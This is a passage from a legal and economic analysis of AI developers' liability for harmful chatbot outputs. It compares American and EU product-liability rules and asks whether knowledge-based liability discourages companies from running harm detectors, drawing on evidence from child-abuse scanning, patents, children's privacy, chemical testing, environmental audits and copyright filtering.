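Suppose the forager's friend sues the developer. The forager could also sue if he had eaten the mushroom, though his own carelessness might reduce his damages.

| Question | American design-defect law | European directive |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover the chatbot? | Unsettled; the claim should concern the missing check and not the words | Yes, as software, though the developer may call the answer mere information |
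| What must the friend prove? | A reasonable alternative design that would probably have prevented the illness | A lack of the safety the public may expect, which caused the illness |
| Can the friend get the developer's test results? | Yes, through the ordinary exchange of evidence before trial | Yes, if the claim is plausible; the court presumes a defect if the developer refuses |
| Does a general disclaimer help the developer? | Possibly, as evidence of what users expected | Not enough to make the chatbot safe |
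| When does ignorance excuse the developer? | When an expert could not have foreseen the risk | When the most advanced accessible knowledge could not reveal the defect |

Some invented numbers illustrate the American test. In one year, 200,000 people ask the chatbot whether a wild mushroom is safe, and 40 times it approves a poisonous one. Checking answers against field guides would stop 30 of those errors, delay everyone by a few seconds and wrongly alarm 2,000 people. The check is therefore a strong alternative design. Because it would stop three in four of the errors, it would also probably have stopped the one that hurt the friend.

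Now suppose the developer already runs this check, and the forager's answer was one of the ten that got through. The friend's expert proposes a stricter check that would stop three of the ten but would wrongly alarm 60,000 people. Many users would learn to ignore so many alarms. The stricter check would have had only a 30 per cent chance of stopping the forager's answer. That is too low to prove it would probably have done so, unless the expert can show that the check recognises this species. American law therefore puts strong pressure on developers to add a check if they have none, but much less pressure to improve one that is reasonably good.

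Under the directive, the friend could win without the stricter check by persuading a court that the public is entitled to expect a chatbot not to call a deadly mushroom safe. The developer could hardly claim that the defect was undiscoverable, because the correct description was in its training data. The forager's carelessness in trusting one answer would not reduce the friend's compensation, because the directive does not reduce a maker's liability when a third party also contributed to the harm.

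The developer's best argument under EU law is that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to apply grated horseradish to the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive also excludes the content of digital files such as e-books. But a chatbot is software that composes its answer while it runs, rather than a file holding a finished text, and the directive covers damage that software causes through its execution. The friend has the better argument, but a court will have to settle the point.

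### Speech, innovation and open models

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred Garcia's claims because users have a right to receive what its chatbots produce. Conway let the company rely on its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She cited a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who doubted whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decision to an AI model. This reasoning does not fully answer the company's objection, because people can have an interest in reading an answer that nobody consciously wrote. A duty to filter answers also affects words more directly than a duty to check ages.

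Cases about aeronautical charts offer a better reply. Courts have treated the charts as products when their errors led to crashes. The judges in the mushroom encyclopedia case accepted those decisions, but compared a chart to a compass and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. A chatbot works like a compass when it tells someone whether to eat the mushroom in his hand, while its essay on mushroom hunting is closer to the book.

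Harm to innovation is a serious concern. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman warns that claimants' lawyers could "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". Vaccines provide a precedent. Lawsuits in the 1980s helped drive two of the three American makers of a combined childhood vaccine out of the market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund that compensates injured children without proof of fault and by limiting suits against the makers.

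The American design test partly meets this objection because, like negligence, it makes developers liable only for omitting worthwhile precautions. The objection has more force against the European directive, which requires no alternative design and lets member states withdraw the defence for undiscoverable risks. Even there, developers are liable only for the listed kinds of damage, and the public may come to expect less than perfect answers. If liability began to drive useful services away, a fund like the one for vaccine injuries could address the problem and still compensate the injured.

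Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, cannot see how people use the models or make users install updates. Filters that run on the developer's servers do not cover downloaded copies, and users can remove safeguards that the developer trained into the model.

The directive exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects instead. Someone who substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control, for example by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible as its manufacturer. An owner's failure to install an available safety update does not count against the developer. The AI LEAD Act would similarly excuse a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a deployer's unauthorised and unanticipated modification.

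A developer that expects people to remove its safeguards has a weaker excuse when they do. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a 17-year-old lost his hand in a meat grinder after someone had removed its safety guard. Hobart had sold the grinder with the guard, but had learned that many buyers were taking the guards off. New York's highest court held that a maker can have a duty to warn of the danger of such a modification, even when the modification defeats a claim that the design was defective. A company that releases a model's weights can usually foresee that some people will remove the safeguards. It cannot stop all of them, but it can test the model without its safeguards before release, tell deployers what it finds, and consider whether to release that version at all.

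## Do these rules discourage detection? A worked model and the evidence

Testing an AI model without its safeguards and running a filter while people use it both cost money. The developer may also be held responsible for what it finds. Whether it saves money by not testing or filtering depends on which harms the law makes it pay for. A simple worked example with invented numbers makes the legal rules easier to compare.

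### The model

Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000 harmful outputs a year, and each does $5,000 of harm to someone outside the company, for a total of $5.0 million. The developer can run a detection tool for $1.0 million a year, including the cost of false alarms. The tool flags 80 per cent of the harmful outputs, and the company blocks 90 per cent of those, which prevents 720 harms and leaves 280. The tool misses 200 of the 280. Staff read the flags on the other 80 but release the outputs anyway, perhaps because managers think blocking them would annoy paying customers.

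The tool prevents $3.6 million of harm and costs $1.0 million, so the total cost to society falls from $5.0 million to $2.4 million. The table shows what the developer itself would pay if every victim with a valid claim sued and won.

| Legal rule | Without the detector | With the detector | Cheaper for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $5.0m, for all 1,000 harms | $2.4m, for 280 harms and the detector | Detector |
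| Actual knowledge | $0 | $1.4m, for the 80 harms that staff knew about and the detector | No detector |
| Intent | $0 | $1.0m, for the detector | No detector |
| Negligence, if a careful developer would run the detector | $3.6m, for the 720 harms it would have prevented | $1.0m to $1.4m, depending on whether releasing the 80 was careless | Detector |
| Safe harbour for developers that run the detector | Whatever the law outside the safe harbour imposes | $1.0m | Depends on the law outside |

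Only strict liability makes the developer's costs equal the total cost to society. Negligence leads to the same decision as long as a court agrees that a careful developer would run the tool. Under Learned Hand's formula, the court should agree, because the tool costs $1.0 million and prevents $3.6 million of harm. For a smaller service with the same tool cost but fewer than about 278 harmful outputs a year, the tool would cost more than the harm it prevents, so the developer would not be negligent for going without it.

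Under an actual-knowledge rule, the developer pays $1.0 million for the detection tool and another $400,000 because its staff knew about 80 of the harms. It can avoid the second cost by leaving the log unread, so that its staff don't learn of the harms, or by blocking every output the tool flags, which also blocks lawful answers. Under an intent rule, knowing about the 80 harms costs the developer nothing, but it still has no legal reason to buy the tool. *Cox* replaced a knowledge rule with an intent rule for contributory copyright claims.

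The value of the safe harbour depends on the liability rule that applies outside it. Under strict liability, a developer would spend $1.0 million to avoid $5.0 million in liability, but under an actual-knowledge rule it would have no such liability to avoid.

The effect of a safe harbour also depends on its conditions. *Organizational Misconduct*, an article on American corporate liability, describes a shift since 1991 from automatic liability for employees' wrongs towards liability that depends on whether the company took care. Courts and agencies typically judge that by whether the company had internal compliance structures. If a safe harbour for AI required only that the developer run some detector, a $100,000 tool that spots just 10 per cent of harmful outputs would qualify. The developer would save $900,000 by choosing it, but at the same blocking rate it would prevent only 90 harms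 instead of 720. The extra 630 harms would cost other people $3.15 million.

### What would reverse the result

The actual-knowledge row ignores willful blindness, which courts treat as knowledge. Suppose a court that found the developer willfully blind would make it pay $5.0 million for all 1,000 harms. Running the detector costs $1.4 million, so going without it becomes the worse choice once the chance of that finding exceeds 28 per cent (1.4 ÷ 5.0). If the court counted only the 800 outputs that the tool would have spotted, the threshold would be 35 per cent.

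Either figure is high for an ordinary developer, because one that never bought a detector usually has neither the belief nor the deliberate act of avoidance that *Global-Tech* requires. The risk is much more realistic for a company that had a detector, saw what it found and switched it off.

Reputation could also reverse the result. Preventing 720 harms is worth the $1.4 million if each harm costs the developer more than about $1,950 in goodwill. A 14 per cent chance of a willful blindness finding combined with a loss of about $970 per harm would also be enough. A chatbot that helps to poison somebody will cost its developer far more than $1,950 in goodwill, but the copied lyric in the café's jingle may cost nothing, because few people will ever connect it with the chatbot.

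The strict liability and negligence rows, by contrast, are too optimistic, because many victims never find out what happened or can't prove it. Under either rule, the detector saves the developer $3.6 million multiplied by the share of victims who win, so it pays for itself only if at least 28 per cent of them do. The roof builder who never learns why customers stopped calling won't sue, so he puts no pressure on anyone under any legal standard.

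### Detection as a source of evidence

The result for strict liability is an old one in the economics of law. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell 1992) argues that a party that must pay for all the harm it causes also gains the full benefit of learning how to avoid it, so it has the right incentive to investigate. Negligence works equally well if courts ask whether the party should have learned more. But if they judge its care only against what it happened to know, the developer without a detector pays nothing instead of $3.6 million. So it matters a great deal that product liability law holds makers to what an expert would know.

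This result assumes that investigating does not make the developer easier to sue, but a log of flags can. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) examines the same problem in companies that police their own employees. Internal policing prevents some wrongdoing but also produces evidence of the rest, and a strictly liable company pays more when more of that wrongdoing is discovered.

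Suppose in the model that, without a detector, 30 per cent of victims can prove their claims, so the strictly liable developer expects to pay $1.5 million. With the detector, it pays $1.0 million for the tool and a share of the remaining $1.4 million of harm. If the detector's log raises the victims' success rate above about 36 per cent, the detector costs more than it saves. Arlen and Kraakman preferred to combine the two approaches, keeping the company liable but reducing its penalty if it policed itself properly. The chatbot company would then pay the victims of the 80 released outputs in full but face smaller fines or no punitive damages.

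A duty to publish test results can also discourage testing. Suppose a maker can run a safety test for $100,000, and good and bad results are equally likely. Publishing a good result would raise its profits by $400,000, and publishing a bad one would lower them by the same amount. If the maker may keep quiet about a bad result, its average gain before the cost of the test is $200,000, so it runs the test. If it must publish either way, the average gain is zero, so it does not.

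That is the intuition behind the result in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell 2012). For any given amount of information, consumers are better off if firms must disclose it, but firms gather more when they may stay silent. An earlier version, Polinsky and Shavell (2006), found the same effect under negligence. Under strict liability the two disclosure rules are equivalent, because the firm pays for the harm whether or not customers know about the risk.

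The argument assumes that buyers can't tell a maker that is hiding a bad result from one that never tested. A hospital can often solve this problem by refusing to buy from any supplier that won't show its results, but the café owner doesn't have that power. A law that requires developers to disclose only "known" failures, as the RISE Act would, therefore needs a separate duty to test.

### Europe's interruptions to scanning

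The best natural experiment concerns child abuse images. EU privacy law generally forbids companies from processing the content of private messages without users' consent. On 21 December 2020 this rule began to apply to email and online chat too, before legislators had agreed on an exception for software that scans for abuse. BBC's *Facebook child abuse detection hit by new EU rules* reports that Facebook then switched off its detection tools for private messages in the EU. Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn, Roblox and Yubo kept theirs on.

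The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for companies' reports, recorded a drop of about 58 per cent in reports concerning EU countries, which lasted until the EU adopted a temporary exception in 2021. *EU Failure on Child Safety* (2026), by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images, puts the same fall at 58 per cent in 18 weeks.

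One company's decision probably explains most of it. In the first nine months of 2020, about 2.3 million reports involved offenders or victims in the EU, and the BBC describes the overwhelming majority of all reports as coming from Facebook. Its dominance lasted. European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives these numbers of images and other items that companies identified as abuse material in the EU:

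| Company | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook's parent company) | 3.6 million | 1.5 million |
| Microsoft | More than 9,000 | More than 5,800 |
| Google | 1,558 | 1,824 |
| LinkedIn | 2 | 1 |

The size of the 58 per cent drop in 2020 could partly reflect ordinary variation. Meta's count more than halved between 2023 and 2024, although the law stayed the same, and the number of files in NCMEC's reports on the EU fell from 5.24 million in 2022 to 2.65 million in 2024 without an interruption in the legal basis. The legal change is still the most plausible cause of the 2020 drop, which was much faster and began when Facebook switched off its tools.

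The exception lapsed again from 3 April to 31 July 2026, and this time companies behaved differently. On the day it expired, Microsoft's *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety* (2026) announced that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap would continue their voluntary action on messaging services. *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) found that Germany's federal police still received more than 10,000 tips a month, although they had warned of a drastic fall. The number had dipped slightly, but the police said it often fluctuates and they could not link the dip to the lapse.

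The difference between the two years suggests that companies respond to their own estimate of legal risk, which can change while the text of the law does not. The IWF says EU law did not explicitly prohibit scanning during the gap, although it left companies uncertain. Meister reports that companies relied on other legal grounds, such as the Digital Services Act or their terms of service. By 2026 they also knew that public criticism had followed the 2020 shutdown. Meister's figures cover only one country and the first part of the gap, so they do not rule out a larger fall elsewhere.

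For AI developers, the 2020 episode shows that a legal threat can make a large company turn off a working detector within days. But that threat concerned the search itself, while the model's actual-knowledge row concerns what happens after a search succeeds. American reporting law is the better comparison for that row because its duty begins only when a provider finds something. Meta searched despite that duty and found 1.5 million items in a single year.

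This is strong evidence that companies sometimes search even when knowledge brings duties. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because matching known images is accurate and cheap, and few companies want to be seen as tolerating child abuse. Google reported that human reviewers rejected 0.54 per cent of the items that its matching software flagged in 2024. Yubo, which also looks for new images and for adults grooming children, reported an error rate of 13 per cent. Detecting defamation or dangerous advice is more like Yubo's task than Google's.

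False alarms also harm people outside the company. According to Meister, only slightly more than half of the tips that reached the German police concerned anything criminal under German law. IWF's *‘Irresponsible failure’* (2026) reports that some members of the European Parliament opposed extending the exception on privacy grounds.

The renewed exception runs until April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). Operators of these services cannot read messages in transit. Protecting users from criminals and governments is reason enough to offer encryption, but it also means the operator knows much less about what users do. The same is true of a developer whose model runs entirely on the user's computer.

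### Patents and children's ages

Patent law provides an older example of deliberate ignorance. An infringer is liable even without knowing of the patent, but a court may triple the damages if the infringement was willful. Lawyers have therefore often advised companies to tell their engineers not to read patents. In 2002 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, told other programmers that they were better off not looking at patents, since they could not then infringe knowingly. In 2003 the law professor Mark Lemley and the litigator Ragesh Tangri described the practice and proposed changing the rule behind it.

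The advice makes financial sense if tripling is certain, because reading patents then saves money only if it lets the engineers avoid more than two thirds of the infringements they would otherwise commit. Each one that remains costs three times as much. In practice courts triple damages much less often, which makes reading more worthwhile.

Surveys show that many people do not read patents, but not that the damages rule is the reason. When Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson surveyed companies in 2003, 65 per cent disagreed that they always searched for patents before starting a development project. John Walsh and colleagues found in 2005 that only about 5 per cent of academic biomedical researchers regularly checked for patents on what they used in their work. Few of those academics had reason to fear triple damages. Patents are numerous, long and hard to interpret, so people would ignore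 most of them under any rule.

A flag in the jingle case is much easier to use than a patent, because it identifies one song and one answer. Copyright's extra damages for willful infringement would therefore reduce the value of a filter but not eliminate it. Suppose the developer is a direct copier, and a court makes it pay five times the usual amount for each of the 80 outputs that staff knowingly released. Five is the ratio between the maximum statutory awards for willful and ordinary infringement. The developer would pay $4.0 million with the detector and $5.0 million without it. The multiplier would have to exceed 7.5 for the developer to pay less without the detector.

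American law on children's privacy rewards ignorance more directly. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, a general-audience service needs a parent's consent to collect a child's personal data only if it has "actual knowledge" that the child is under 13. Many such services ban under-13s in their terms and ask new users for a date of birth, which a child can make up.

In 2011 danah boyd and colleagues surveyed 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14. Of those with a 12-year-old, 55 per cent said the child had a Facebook account, although Facebook's minimum age was 13. Most of them had known when the child signed up, and 76 per cent had helped to create the account. The rule therefore left Facebook formally unaware of underage accounts that many parents knew about.

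That survey measured how many children got through, so it can't show what Facebook would have done under a different rule. Other evidence suggests that companies sometimes know more than they admit. In 2019 YouTube paid $170 million to settle claims by the Federal Trade Commission and New York's attorney general that it had promoted its popularity with children to toy companies while telling an advertising firm that it had no users under 13. In a 2023 suit, a group of states alleged that Meta had received more than 1.1 million reports of under-13s on Instagram since 2019 and had closed only a fraction of the accounts. Neither company admitted wrongdoing, but both were accused of already knowing that they had users under 13. An actual-knowledge rule is supposed to cover such cases, yet public authorities still took years to bring them.

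A British rule that does not depend on knowledge had a much quicker effect. From 25 July 2025, services that allow pornography had to use effective age checks. A trade association of age-checking companies soon counted about five million extra checks a day. The association benefits from high numbers, and some users avoided the checks by hiding their location. Even so, the same technology had been on sale for years, and most companies did not buy it until the law required it.

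For chatbots, the closest equivalent is a system that estimates a user's age from the conversation. OpenAI announced one in September 2025, three weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. It had no general duty under American law to build the system, but the lawsuit makes the announcement poor evidence that companies detect children's ages without legal pressure.

### Chemicals and environmental audits

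Wendy Wagner, a law professor, argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that American injury law discourages chemical companies from testing because the victim must prove that the chemical can cause the disease. If the manufacturer has not studied its product, that proof often does not exist. A study that finds a danger gives victims the evidence they need, but a study that finds none is rarely conclusive enough to prevent lawsuits. Wagner proposed that when a manufacturer has not done basic testing, courts should presume that its product caused the disease and require the manufacturer to prove the product harmless.

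Much information was missing. In 1998, 25 years after *Borel* set out a duty to test, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed nearly 3,000 chemicals that American companies made or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year. It found no publicly available results from a basic set of toxicity tests for 43 per cent of them, and a full set of results for only 7 per cent.

But the figures don't show whether companies avoided testing because they feared liability or simply because tests cost money and Congress had not required them before sale for most chemicals. The agency then asked manufacturers to supply the missing data and let them know that it could compel tests if they refused. They agreed to provide data on more than 2,000 of the chemicals. This suggests a practical remedy, since companies that had not tested under decades of liability law did much more once a regulator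 named the products and the tests.

Ignorance protects a chatbot developer less than it protected a chemical manufacturer, because outsiders can test a chatbot more easily than they could trace a chemical's harms. A cancer may appear thirty years after exposure, and only specialists can investigate its cause. Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot about poisonous mushrooms a thousand times and count the errors. Ignorance protects the developer more when harms appear only in private conversations, such as encouragement of a suicidal user, since outsiders cannot see how often those occur.

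Environmental law also offers evidence on the effects of protecting companies that investigate themselves. An environmental audit is a company's own check for breaches of pollution rules. In the 1990s companies complained that regulators and claimants could use audit reports against them. Many states responded with laws that kept the reports confidential or waived penalties for violations that companies found and disclosed. Since 1995 the EPA has waived the punitive part of its fines when a company finds a violation through its own checks, reports it promptly and corrects it.

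In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than half of companies said they would audit more if they faced lower penalties for problems they found and fixed. Of those that already audited, more than 90 per cent said one reason was to find violations before inspectors did. Companies had an interest in giving the first answer, because legislators were then considering whether to lower those penalties. The second answer suggests that fear of inspection was already leading companies to audit.

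Studies of what companies actually did give the protections a smaller role:

- The National Conference of State Legislatures reported in 1998 that state laws protecting audits had made no clear difference to whether companies audited.
- Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico (2004) compared violations that companies disclosed under the EPA's policy with those that the agency found itself. The disclosed ones were typically minor, and many concerned missing paperwork.
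- Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) studied which facilities made such disclosures. A facility was more likely to do so if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against it, and also if it had immunity from prosecution for what it disclosed.
- Mary Evans, Lirong Liu and Sarah Stafford (2011) examined manufacturers' audits of hazardous waste in Michigan, which offers legal protection for audits, and found no evidence that audits improved compliance in the long run.

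None of these studies assigned protection at random, and states that passed such laws may have differed in other ways. Disclosure also measures detection only partially, since a company can find a violation and fix it without reporting it. Still, Short and Toffel's results fit the model well. Immunity removes the penalty for knowing, and the threat of inspection makes ignorance risky, so they should work best together. If a developer had legal protection for reporting its flags but no regulator tested its model, it might report mostly trivial ones.

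### Detectors that companies built without a duty

YouTube launched the matching system now called Content ID in October 2007, although the copyright safe harbour did not require it to search for anything. Copyright owners supply reference copies of their songs and films, and the software compares every upload with them. The owner of matched material can block the video, track its audience or take a share of the advertising revenue. Most choose the revenue, and YouTube had paid copyright owners about $9 billion through the system by the end of 2022.

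Revenue can change the model's result without any change in the law. Under an intent rule, the detector costs the developer $1.0 million and saves it nothing in liability, but the developer would still buy it if each of the 800 matches earned more than $1,250. Matching let YouTube run advertisements on clips that had been unlicensed, and it helped the company win the cooperation of record companies and film studios.

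Content ID is still weak evidence that legal pressure is unnecessary. Viacom had sued YouTube for more than $1 billion seven months before the launch, and nobody knew then how far the safe harbour would extend. The system also makes errors that unpaid uploaders have to correct. In the first half of 2021 it produced more than 700 million claims. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1 per cent of them, and about 60 per cent of the disputes ended in the uploader's favour. The low dispute rate may mean that nearly all the claims were right, or that many uploaders did not bother to object.

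A chatbot company could copy the business model for lyrics by licensing songs and using its filter to work out whom to pay. It could not do so for most other harms, because detecting them would bring in no revenue. For example, the company would earn nothing by detecting a false accusation of fraud against a roof builder or correcting advice about a mushroom.

AI companies nevertheless run filters for several of these harms. OpenAI's classifiers flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, when no American statute required the company to scan conversations for threats. Anthropic searched the records of its own tests in 2026 and published the intrusions it found. Both companies exposed themselves to criticism or lawsuits by looking. They must have expected that not looking would be worse for them, whether through lost customers, stricter regulation or harm that their staff wanted to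 prevent.

These examples are a biased sample, because outsiders rarely learn about detectors that a company considered and rejected. They are also little evidence of how good the detectors are. A company worried about its reputation will look hardest for outputs that could make headlines, such as instructions for weapons, and less hard for mistakes about people who aren't well known. In the model, the detector is justified under an intent rule only if each harm it prevents would have cost the company about $1,390 in lost reputation, and a false claim about a local builder is unlikely to cost it that much.

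#### Vendors' promises to pay

Some vendors have created a private version of the conditional safe harbour. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued by copyright owners over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay any resulting judgments, provided the customers had used the products' built-in guardrails and content filters. For some services Microsoft lists the required settings, including one that blocks text matching protected material. Google and OpenAI made comparable promises later that year, and their terms also exclude customers who switch off or ignore the filters.

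Such a promise, called an indemnity, puts the vendor close to the strict liability row of the model, because the vendor must pay for customers' infringements whether or not anyone knew about them. In that row, the detector reduces the vendor's cost from $5.0 million to $2.4 million, so the vendor wants the filter to work and the customer to leave it on. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI accepted this liability by contract, which suggests they thought their filters good enough to make the risk affordable.

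Indemnities are weaker evidence of how well the filters perform. Vendors don't publish how many claims they have paid, and a promise costs little if rights owners rarely sue customers. The promises also mostly cover intellectual property claims against paying business customers, so the café owner on a free account, the builder and the forager would get nothing.

The exclusions can also once again favor tools that give no warnings. OpenAI's terms withdraw the protection if the customer knew or should have known that the output was infringing or likely to infringe. If an advertising agency sees a notice that a jingle may be copied and runs it anyway, it loses the indemnity, which is sensible. But an agency that receives many mistaken notices must investigate each one or risk losing its protection, while a rival whose tool gives no notices keeps its own. A vendor can avoid this by having its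 filter block probable copies and by stating that a notice counts against the customer only if it identifies the matching song.
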